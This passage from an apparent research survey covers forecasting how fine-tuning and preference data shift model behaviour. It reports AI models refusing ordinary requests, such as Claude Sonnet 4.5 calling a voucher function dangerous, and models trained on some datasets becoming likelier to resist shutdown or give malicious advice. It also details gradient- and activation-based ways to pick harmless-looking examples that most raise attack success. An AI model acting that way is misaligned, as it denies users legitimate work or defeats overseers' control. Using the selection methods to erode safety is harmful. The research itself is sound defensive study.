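Moya and colleagues study a remedy that adds ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant trait. Each answer is equally likely to be labeled "chosen", so the trait doesn't predict the label in these pairs. A tie has no effect if the model's implied rewards for the two answers are already equal, and its effect usually grows with the difference between them. Choosing the most useful ties reduced reliance on the trait about as much as adding a larger random set. But developers have to know which trait to vary, so they need a forecast before they can use this method.

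### Patterns in mixed datasets

Unintended patterns also arise when developers combine datasets that each make sense alone. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the result "chunky" post-training in their paper of that name. They studied Tülu 3's SFT data, which has about 940,000 examples from many sources. SFT data has no rejected answers, so these patterns link a feature of the prompt to a type of answer.

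Tülu 3's training data includes CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches models to refuse some requests and challenge false assumptions. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to also deny true assumptions in questions of this form. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

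Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model. When they removed some of the 250 examples or added correctly answered questions about real inventions, the model denied fewer true statements and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced denials of true statements, so the model's broader tendency to contradict users had contributed.

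The 250 examples are only about 0.03% of the data, so a forecaster can't dismiss a pattern just because it is rare, even though Bhalla and colleagues found that rare prompt clusters were harder to predict. A rare pattern may matter more when nothing else in the data contradicts it. Before the researchers added their examples, the data may have contained few questions about real inventions to show the model where the correction should stop.

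Other patterns came from the style of the prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formal language by writing unrequested code. Similar accidental patterns may explain some over-refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary voucher-handling function and called the request dangerous, but its training data is private and the cause is uncertain.

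The researchers' tracing tool starts from a known bad answer, finds training answers that resemble it, and counts which features their prompts share. A developer could run similar counts before training to look for prompt features that nearly always come with one type of answer. Deciding which correlations matter would be hard, since the tool sorts prompt features into 25,000 clusters and most of the correlations are probably harmless.

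### Answers that the pairs leave out

The tilt formula gives a probability for every possible answer, but DPO compares only the answers in its pairs. Suppose a model can respond to an unsafe request by refusing, complying directly, or complying in the form of a story, and the pairs compare only refusals with direct compliance. The table shows two possible results of training, in percent.

| | Refuse | Comply directly | Comply in a story |
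|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Result A | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| Result B | 9 | 1 | 90 |

In both results, A and B, the model is nine times as likely to refuse as to comply directly. The DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both. But the model answers harmfully 19% of the time in A and 91% in B.

The tilted model is the best fit to DPO's loss only if the comparisons connect all the answers the starting model might give, directly or through a chain of other answers. No dataset can do this for long texts, so developers rely on the model to treat similar answers alike and on training to change it only gradually. This makes a result as extreme as B unlikely, but milder versions occur, since DPO often makes both the chosen and the rejected answer less likely.

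Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model is less prone to this problem, because the model generates its own answers during training. If it started to write more stories, the penalty would apply to them. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, which is 0.63 for A and 1.83 for B, so it favors A even if the scorer rates stories the same as other answers. The scorer still has to be accurate on whatever answers the model learns to give.

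Before using DPO, a developer can sample the starting model's answers to unsafe prompts and check whether the preference pairs include each kind of answer. The data doesn't control the probability of any kind that is missing.

The starting model also limits what the pairs can teach. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a trait that appears in 0.001% of answers would still be rare after a hundredfold increase. Bhalla and colleagues saw this limit when they planted traits, such as constant talk of goblins, in Dolci. Rewriting about 5% of the preference pairs was not enough to teach the traits without damaging the model's general abilities. They also had to rewrite about 5% of the SFT answers, so that the model occasionally showed each trait before DPO began. So the same pairs can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another, depending on what each model learned earlier.

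## Predicting from the untrained model's activations and gradients

The same data can affect models differently, so some forecasters run it through the model before training and record the model's internal activity. "Untrained" here means not yet trained on the new data, though the model has usually had earlier training, including safety training.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Training data can make a model less safe even when no example in it looks harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random examples from the general instruction dataset Alpaca. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. It rose from 0% to 85.7% in a version of the model that had first learned refusals from 256 additional safety examples.

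The older Llama-2-7B-Chat changed much less. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) also used 100 random Alpaca examples, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and attack success rose from 0% to 13%. The two groups used different test requests and judges, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

The training method matters too. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. After 100 examples, attacks succeeded only 2.4% of the time, although the LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size.

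To find the cause, Guo and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favored words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant answer. In the damaged model, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success in one damaged model from 59.6% to 2.1%. The model apparently still recognized harmful requests but no longer acted on this. Training on ordinary helpful answers can shift the balance between the refusal and compliance signals, so searching the data for harmful content would miss the danger.

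### What activations and gradients measure

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, has 48 layers that each produce 5,120 numbers per token. The model treats two texts as similar when their activations are similar, even if a human reader would see little in common between them.

G-Vendi uses gradients to measure variety. An example's gradient shows how a small training step on that example would change the model's parameters. It depends on the target answer, so the same request gives different gradients when paired with a refusal and with a compliant answer. Gradients take more computation than activations and describe only the next training step.

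### Matching examples to known harmful ones

He et al. searched for the harmless-looking training examples that most damage a model's safety. They used keywords to filter harmful content and refusals out of the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly. They then used two methods to compare each remaining example with ten harmful requests about illegal activities.

Representation matching takes the final layer's activation at the last token of each answer. For each known harmful example, it picks the ordinary examples with the most similar activations. Gradient matching gives each example z the score

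score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the example's gradient, scaled to length 1. The vector g_harm is the average gradient for the ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. The researchers used only the first ten tokens of each answer, since these usually show whether the model is refusing.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples that each method ranked highest, then tested it on 520 harmful requests. The table shows attack success in percent, averaged over five runs.

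| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 examples chosen by activation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| The whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

For comparison, training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems, possibly because harmful answers are often written as lists of steps.

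The safe answers were essential for gradient matching. When the researchers scored Alpaca examples only by similarity to harmful ones, the 100 lowest-scoring examples did more damage than the 100 highest (53.1% against 46.6%). When the score also used the safe answers, the figure for the lowest-scoring examples was 3.8%. The harmful and safe answers respond to the same requests, so subtracting one average from the other probably cancels the effect of topic and leaves the difference between complying and refusing.

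The ranking works less well on newer models. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples that gradient matching ranked least dangerous, attacks still succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. So removing the examples ranked most dangerous would not have kept this model safe.

### Scoring the push toward danger

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compare each example with whole training runs instead of with ten requests. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues of earlier sections.) Their method is called SQSD, for sample-level quantification of safety degradation. It takes three steps:

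1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on unsafe answers and subtract the original parameters from the new ones. The result is the danger direction.
2. Train another copy with DPO on safety preference data and subtract in the same way to get the safety direction.
3. For each candidate example, calculate the parameter change from one training step. The score is the dot product of this change with the danger direction minus its dot product with the safety direction, added up over the model's weight matrices.

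The method first scales the change in each matrix to length 1, because examples with short answers otherwise get high scores even when they do little damage.

The researchers ranked the examples in Dolly by score, formed five groups of 1,000 ranging from the highest scores to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives the attack success in percent for SQSD and for He and colleagues' gradient matching.

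| Model | Method | Highest scores | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Gradient matching | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SQSD | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient matching | 56.6 | 50.4 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQSD | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Gradient matching | 22.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
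| Llama-2-7B | SQSD | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

On Qwen3-8B, the examples that gradient matching rated most dangerous did the least damage. SQSD ordered all five groups correctly on this model, as it did in ten of the 12 settings overall. A simpler method, using a reward model that scored each example's safety from its text alone, came fairly close to SQSD at separating the highest and lowest groups, with an average gap of 43.8 points compared with 49.9. It was much worse at ordering the groups in between.

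SQSD scores also carried over to other models. Scores from Qwen3-8B ranked the groups correctly for Llama-3.1-8B, but attack success was still 28% after training Llama on the lowest-scoring group. When the scores came from Llama itself, attack success after training on the lowest-scoring group was at most 14%.

SQSD also needs more than the untrained model, because it requires reference training and calculates its scores at points where the model's safety is especially sensitive to change, such as a checkpoint partway through fine-tuning. In one test, attack success for the highest-scoring group was 38.4% with a less sensitive starting point, compared with 71.3% originally, so the scores were worse at finding the dangerous examples. The extra work makes most sense for a developer who will screen many datasets for the same model.

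Gradient methods used to be too slow for large datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's SFT data in about an hour on eight processors, by calculating gradients for only the last four blocks of layers in a small model (0.6 billion parameters). They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers and trained other models on the rest.

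For Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell from 38.0% with the full data to 30.3%. Removing a random 20% gave 40.0%, and removing examples that a language model chose by reading them gave 39.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, attack success fell from 11.7% to 7.0%, but random removal alone lowered it to 9.7%. Over-refusal did not rise in either model, so the models weren't safer just because they refused more.

The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in each of two safety datasets within Tülu 3, including some plain refusals. It measured similarity only to unsafe answers, with no safe answers for contrast, so it may partly have detected dangerous topics rather than unsafe answers. Removing more data eventually increased attack success, which rose to 39.0% for Llama 3.2 1B when the researchers discarded 40% of the data.

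### Narrow flaws with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flaw leads to broad bad behavior, is harder to predict. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The training data and the resulting behavior have different topics, so a forecaster needs to find a connection inside the model.

Reddy and colleagues looked for such a signal in the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar secure ones. They measured how closely each example's gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers from a model that had become misaligned. In the misaligned models, insecure code tended to match more closely, with an AUROC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. In the same models before training on insecure code, the figures were 0.552 and 0.431, close to chance. The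 signal was therefore clear only after the models had become misaligned. The test on the models before training also used harmful answers from the misaligned model, which a forecaster would not have.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a faint signal of emergent misalignment before training. Nadaf calculated how far the first training step on insecure code would shift Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct toward misaligned answers on 75 groups of unrelated prompts. In 69% of the groups, the shift was larger than for the same code presented as teaching material, but on average it was only about 7% larger.

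The first step also predicted which prompts would move most during training, with a correlation of about 0.8. But it predicted poorly which dataset was dangerous. A step on harmless chat data pointed toward misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did. After training, the models trained on the teaching version gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on the plain insecure code, although the first step suggested they would give fewer.

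Predictions from activations have a similar limitation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) used a model's activations on test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, to predict how harmless its answers to each question would be afterward. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, but fitting this relationship required the trained model's scores on other questions. Some questions were more vulnerable than others, and knowing which could help a developer choose what to test, but the method doesn't forecast the effect of a new dataset.

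### Adding the average activation

The methods above mostly rank examples or questions. Wang and colleagues, whose forecasts of favorite animals and places appeared in the first section, predict a rate for the whole dataset. They call the task Data2Behavior, and their method has four steps:

1. Run each training example through the untrained model and record the activation at its last token in every layer.
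2. Average these activations over the dataset, which gives one vector h for each layer.
3. Ask the model the test questions, and replace each layer's activation a with a + αh while it answers. The number α sets the strength of the change.
4. Measure how often the behavior appears. This rate is the forecast.

The idea is that the average contains faint traces of what the examples have in common, and that adding it to the activations makes those traces strong enough to affect the answers. In data that favored New York, the activations did give the city's name a higher probability than in ordinary data, even though the name never appeared. The difference grew as the model read further into each example.

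The safety tests used Qwen3-14B and four datasets with no openly harmful requests. Two datasets contained general instructions, and the other two contained secure and insecure code. Before training, the model answered 40.75% of the attack prompts harmfully. The table compares the predicted and actual percentages after training, ranked from highest to lowest.

| Dataset | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference in rank |
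|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on safety topics | 47.25 | 41.85 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Other instructions | 52.10 | 44.85 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16. For n datasets without ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences) / ( n(n² − 1) ) = 1 − 6 · 16 / (4 · 15) = −0.6

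The method therefore ranked the datasets worse than guessing would on average. This is weak evidence against it, because a random ranking of the four datasets would do at least this badly 5 times in 24. The actual rates also differ by only six points on a test of 200 prompts, so the true order is uncertain. But the predicted rates were little more accurate than a forecast of no change, missing the actual rates by 4.0 points on average compared with 4.2.

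The method predicted a rise for all four datasets, and all four rates rose. This is less impressive than it sounds because the method could predict only a rise or no change. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which they describe as the strongest expression of the behavior while the model still wrote coherently. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, so the strongest expression can't be lower than the rate before training. Being unable to predict a fall is a serious defect for safety data, which developers hope will make harmful answers less common.

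The same rule may explain why the method predicted a rise for New York, where training caused a sharp drop. Training on the biased data cut the share of answers naming the city from 75.8% to 3.4%, but training on ordinary data cut it even further, to 0.8%. The biased data therefore raised the share by 2.6 points relative to ordinary data, so the method may have detected a real but tiny effect while missing the much larger effect of fine-tuning itself.

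Forecasts also varied widely with α, as the results for the two instruction datasets show (in percent).

| Strength α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on safety topics | 48.00 | 46.00 | 40.75 | 43.25 | 47.25 | 0.50 | 41.85 |
| Other instructions | 40.35 | 41.00 | 40.75 | 46.90 | 52.10 | 1.10 | 44.85 |

The published forecasts use α = 2. At α = 3 the model wrote nonsense, which doesn't count as harmful. Forecasts at α = 1 would have been more accurate for both datasets, but a developer who hasn't trained the model has no way to know this.

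For the instructions on safety topics, subtracting the average vector raised the harmful rate about as much as adding it. If the vector pointed toward unsafe behavior, subtracting it should have had the opposite effect. Random vectors lowered the rate to 35.68%, so not every disturbance makes the model less safe. But for this dataset, the rise doesn't seem to depend on the vector's direction. A fairer test would choose α from earlier training runs and keep it fixed for new datasets.

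### Ranking changes in 265 values

The researchers who found that Olmo 3's safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO also tried to predict such changes. They started with a test in which each question requires a choice between two of 265 values, which include goal orientation and luxury. They calculated a score for each value from a model's answers, then ranked the values from most to least favored.

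To make a forecast, they first found a direction in the model's activations for each value, using example answers that favored or opposed it. They then represented each training example as a difference between two activations. For SFT, it was the training answer minus the answer the model would have given by itself. For DPO, it was the chosen answer minus the rejected one. The predicted change in value v is

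prediction(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · w_v

where uᵢ is the difference for example i and w_v is the direction for the value. The researchers use these numbers only to rank the values, because nearly any dataset might have a positive score on a direction that partly reflects general features of text. For comparison, they made the same forecast with gradients and with text embeddings.

They tested the forecasts on several stages of Olmo 3 and on other models, some of which had learned bad medical, financial or sports advice. Most of the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes were positive. Activations worked better for DPO, and text embeddings worked better for SFT. For a dataset of buggy code, the embeddings failed because they represented only ordinary programming, while predictions from activations correlated moderately with the actual changes. This supports using the model's activations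 as well as the text when the data is narrow.

The researchers nevertheless call their results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the 265 values rise and fall together, depending on whether the model refuses more or less. A forecast that got only the direction of the change in refusal right could therefore correlate well across all the values. The researchers rewrote the test to avoid requests that models tend to refuse, but the value changes were still partly related to refusal. Predicting the change in refusal would be useful to a developer of safety data, but it is a much smaller achievement than predicting 265 separate changes.

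The forecast failed for one preference dataset about harmlessness. The dataset's chosen answers were safer than its rejected ones, which suggested that training would make Olmo safer. Olmo became less safe because even the chosen answers were much less safe than its own. For example, if Olmo's answers scored 8 out of 10 for safety, the chosen answers 5 and the rejected ones 2, the chosen answers would score 3 points higher than the rejected ones, but copying them would still lower Olmo's score. A developer can check for this problem by comparing the chosen answers with the untrained model's own.

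### What an average loses

Data2Behavior and the value forecasts both reduce a dataset to an average, so examples that push in opposite directions cancel out. If half of a dataset pushes the model toward refusing and the other half pushes equally hard toward complying, the average is zero, as it would be for data unrelated to refusals. If both halves contain the same kinds of request, training may have little effect. But if one half refuses requests about weapons and the other answers questions about medicine, the model can learn both behaviors.

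Some opposing examples do cancel out. Olmo became safer when the value researchers trained it on only the safer half of a set of ordinary conversations than when they used the whole set. When they kept only the half that opposed the overall change, the effect was weaker and harder to predict. An average can't show in advance which opposing examples will cancel out and which will teach the model to distinguish between cases.

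Rare examples barely change an average, just as rare requests barely change a distribution distance. When Wang and colleagues tested biased favorites, every example came from a source with the same bias, so four examples gave almost the same forecast for Ronald Reagan as 256 did (15.6% and 16.6% at α = 1). The researchers left mixed datasets for future work. Increasing α would not help, because it strengthens the common traits along with the rare one, and the model already produced nonsense at α = 3.

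Yet a few examples can have a large effect. The false inventions that taught Tülu 3 to deny true statements were about 0.03% of its data. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. They added the safety examples in a separate round of training, so the effect might be smaller if the two kinds were mixed. One possible remedy is to split the data before averaging. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) describes a way to break a dataset's gradients into components, each representing a change shared by a cluster of examples. Its clearest components correspond to types of task, and it is not known whether the method would pick out a small group of examples that affects safety.

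An average also gives little information about the size of the effect. Random samples of 100 and 5,000 examples from the same dataset have nearly the same average, but when Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca with LoRA, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

The damage may not grow steadily during training either. In the SQSD experiments, Qwen3-8B was trained on harmless data. Its parameters at first moved quickly in the danger direction, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A gradient from the untrained model describes the start of training, when the model still seems fairly safe. To estimate where the score will end, a developer needs results from earlier runs with a similar model and recipe.

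## Forecasts by language models that read the data

A language model can read training data and predict its effects without access to the target model's internals. It can also detect how examples relate to one another, which an average of activations loses. The main test of this approach is AlignmentForecastBench, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026.

### How the benchmark works

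The benchmark's questions, over 5,000 in all, cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each asks for the probability that SFT on one dataset will make one failure clearly more common in one model. The datasets, most of which have 1,000 examples, fall into three groups:

- Ten have a deliberate flaw in one subject, such as flattering business advice or coding help that is worse than the assistant could give. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only those that had the flaw but would probably get past a safety reviewer.
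- Six contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law, which should do no harm.
- Sixteen are samples from two real training collections, Dolci and UltraChat. The researchers mixed flawed examples into ten of these, at shares of 10% to 50%.

To measure a failure, the researchers ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each. One of the four answers to each question shows the failure. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic answer praises the plan.

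A failure counts as having emerged if its rate passes two tests. First, the rise must be statistically significant across the 200 questions (p < 0.05). Second, the average rise must exceed

threshold = m + K · s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that six harmless datasets cause in the same model. The researchers choose K for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless results cross the threshold. Suppose harmless training raises sycophancy by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The threshold is then 1 point, so a rise from 3% to 5% can count but a rise from 3% to 3.8% cannot.

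The 426 test cases pair the five strongest models with nine datasets that were new to the forecasters. The failure emerged in 22% of the cases.

### Asking a model for a probability

The simplest forecaster is a language model prompted with 100 training examples, a definition of the failure, sample test questions, and the target model's failure rate before training. The table compares this approach with others on the 426 cases. Inkling is an open model from the company Thinking Machines.

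| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 22% | 0.5 | 0.172 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 | – |
| The target model itself | 0.448 | – |
| Inkling, asked directly | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on its own written reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling, trained on outcomes alone | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| The failure's usual rate | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

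Frontier models did poorly when asked directly, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653. On a version of the test where half of the failures emerged, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, which is about chance. The prompts explained the two-part rule but left out the numerical threshold, because calculating it takes six training runs on the target model. The missing threshold may account for some of the poor calibration.

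Language models make better forecasts when they are given the start of a training run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* that the strongest models forecast loss curves about as well as the best curve-fitting method, but only when given the first 20% of each run.

Training Inkling on the outcomes of earlier runs helped, though its Brier score was only slightly better than that of always answering 22%. Training on written reasoning helped less, but the comparison is biased against it. The researchers kept only reasoning that had led to a good forecast, and Inkling rarely predicted the failures that did emerge, so cases with those failures made up 12% of the reasoning examples, compared with 26% of the full training pool.

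### The decomposed forecaster

Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the forecast into parts:

1. An auditor model, GPT-5, searches and samples the dataset, usually reading 100 to 200 examples. It writes a report of up to 200 words on any harmful patterns and how common they are, without knowing the target model or the failure in question.
2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report and some of the examples. For each type of failure, it scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes toward that failure, as a consistent trait and not scattered mistakes. The researchers average five such readings.
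3. The highest of these scores across all failure types becomes the breadth score. The researchers chose it because emergent misalignment seems to come from a generally bad persona, whatever the topic of the data.
4. Logistic regression combines the coherence and breadth scores with the failure's base rate in earlier runs and the target model's own failure rate before training.

The fitted formula is

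p = σ( −1.97 + 0.96 · base rate + 2.40 · breadth − 0.50 · coherence − 0.19 · model's prior rate )

where each input is measured in standard deviations from its average and σ maps the result to a probability. If every input is average, the forecast is 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%, and a base rate that is also one standard deviation higher brings it to 71%.

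Breadth is the highest of the coherence scores, so breadth and coherence are almost perfectly correlated (0.97) and the regression can't separate their effects. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that coherent bad data is safer. Refitting the formula without coherence barely changed its accuracy.

The forecaster's Brier score was 0.134, which is 22% lower than the 0.172 from always predicting a 22% probability. Nearly two-thirds of this improvement is possible without reading the data, since a version that used only the base rate and the model's prior rate scored 0.148. Reading the data matters more when a developer has to choose between datasets. Among cases with the same type of failure, the AUROC was 0.70 without the data and about 0.79 with it.

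Reading the data did not help the forecaster predict which failures a given dataset would cause. Within a dataset, its AUROC was 0.841 both with and without the data. The forecaster mostly uses the fact that some datasets are harmful in general and the fact that some failures are common.

It also gives similar forecasts for different models, because the only input that differs between them is the model's prior rate, which has a small weight. It therefore mostly misses effects that depend on the combination of model and dataset. This would be a serious weakness for refusal data, since over-refusal after training on Egida differed greatly between models.

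The exact AUROC is uncertain because the test has only nine datasets, six of them versions of UltraChat. Across 200 other random splits of models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. More training cases would probably not help much, since performance leveled off at about 1,000.

### Using forecasts to filter data

A developer who expects a dataset to do harm can try to remove the examples responsible. In the method Chen and colleagues tested, the forecaster predicts which failures will emerge. A classifier then receives this forecast and the reasons for it, and removes examples that show those failures. The process repeats until no predicted risk is higher than for harmless data.

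The forecast raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.66 to 0.75 on a mixture of 500 harmless examples, 250 examples of sycophantic advice and 250 examples of deliberately weak coding help. F1 combines the share of bad examples caught with the share of removals that were correct. But the classifier still caught only 21% of the weak coding examples, up from 2%. Part of that gain was due to the prompt's wording, since the classifier caught 9% with a more neutral prompt and no forecast.

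The researchers then filtered out 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations and trained several models on the rest. For comparison, they removed 244 conversations at random instead. The table shows the average rise in the rate of misaligned answers on the multiple-choice test, in percentage points.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
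| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering beat random removal on two models but not on GPT-4.1, and most gains were tiny. UltraChat contains little harmful material to remove. In a version of UltraChat with 10% sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the damage by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron.

Filtering the data had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. The test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model talks with the target for up to 30 turns and a judge rates how concerning the target's behavior is, from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on all the UltraChat data, and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. Even with 1,500 conversations per version, the difference between the last two is indistinguishable from zero. In audits of up to 10 turns, the model trained on filtered data scored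 slightly worse than the one trained on all the data.

This casts some doubt on the benchmark, which defines every outcome by multiple-choice answers. Choosing a bad answer from a list is different from writing one in a long conversation. The benchmark also covers only SFT on small datasets, so its results may not carry over to preference training, reinforcement learning or a full training mixture. Because the researchers put flaws into 20 of the 32 datasets, the forecaster may also overestimate the risk of ordinary data.

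### Harmful data and refusal data

Refusal data is meant to reduce harmful answers across many kinds of request, but the two-part rule labels any fall in the failure rate, however large, "not emerged", the same label it gives to no change.

The benchmark is more useful for over-refusal, which is one of the 16 failures it includes. One of its datasets consists of refusals to answer ordinary history questions. A developer could therefore use this kind of forecaster to predict whether a new refusal dataset will make a model refuse harmless requests. The forecaster's accuracy on real refusal data is unknown.

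### Data with surprising effects

A careful reader can see many of the flaws in AlignmentForecastBench. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,575 datasets whose effects are harder to see. Each is a set of about 150 examples, found by automated search, that looks fairly ordinary but changes a small model's behavior in an unrelated area. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

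Twenty-one machine learning researchers looked at examples from these datasets and chose which of eight behaviors each dataset caused. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess was right 50% of the time. The humans were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. However, 67% of the datasets in this test made models more likely to resist being shut down, so always giving that answer would also have beaten the humans. When only the behavior that the search had aimed for counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time, the humans 21%, and random guessing 12.5%.

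GPT-5.6 Sol did much better here than on AlignmentForecastBench, probably because the task is easier in one respect. It presupposes that the dataset has a side effect, so the forecaster only has to identify it, whereas on AlignmentForecastBench the forecaster has to judge whether an effect will be large enough to count.

Even with this advantage, three versions of GPT-5.6 all failed to name the intended behavior for 20% of the datasets in the full collection. The search favored datasets that language models misjudged, so this rate may not hold for ordinary datasets. Some of the answers counted as failures were correct, because the model named a real effect other than the intended one.

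The side effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues trained five more models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five, which supports forecasting from the data alone. But the share was only 53% for the datasets that all three versions had misjudged, so the effects that are hardest to see in the data also seem to depend more on the model.

### Models that forecast their own behavior

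A model might have information about how training will change it that an outsider can't see. There is little evidence of this so far. On AlignmentForecastBench, target models that forecast their own failures did worse than chance. They were weaker models than the outside forecasters, so they may just be poor at forecasting in general.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared self-prediction with several alternatives. They trained three models toward each of 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, using 50 examples per trait, and measured how the other traits changed. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

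| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best instructions | 0.35 |
| Average effect of training the same model toward other traits | 0.58 |
| Effect of the same training on other models | 0.71 |

Forecasts based on earlier training runs were much more accurate than either kind of language model forecast. The forecast in the third row works even though it does not use the content of the new data, because much of the change was the same whatever the researchers trained for. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shared change moved the model back toward its state before instruction training and made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

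Some effects were also the opposite of what a person might expect. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas forecasts based on how traits go together in human personalities predicted that it would make them less willing.

Training can improve a model's predictions of how it will generalize. In one approach, researchers fine-tune copies of a model on many small datasets and record how the copies answer questions on other topics. They then show the original model a few examples from a dataset and one of those questions, and train it to give the answer that the fine-tuned copy gave. In a test with 100 subjects of mildly bad advice, half of them reserved for testing, a model with 4 billion parameters predicted the level of bad advice better after this training than before it, and better than averages of earlier results. The method did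 not work for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. But it is easy to guess that bad advice will spread from one subject to another. The researchers tried to test more surprising cases, but could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Training a model to predict its own behavior also changes that behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that after such training, models were much better at predicting their own tendency to agree, but the tendency had shifted. A developer therefore has to compare the predictions with the behavior of the newly trained model, or keep the forecaster separate from the model that will be released.

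### Examples in the prompt as a stand-in for training

A developer can put some training examples in a model's prompt and see how it answers other questions, instead of asking it for a forecast. This takes little compute and produces actual answers that a judge can score.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, compared fine-tuning a model with putting a few of the training examples in its prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics, and separately gave the original model five of the same examples in its prompt. On new economics questions, the prompt reproduced most of the political shift. On other topics, such as criminal justice, it usually shifted answers in the same direction as fine-tuning but much less, and it sometimes had no effect where fine-tuning had a substantial one.

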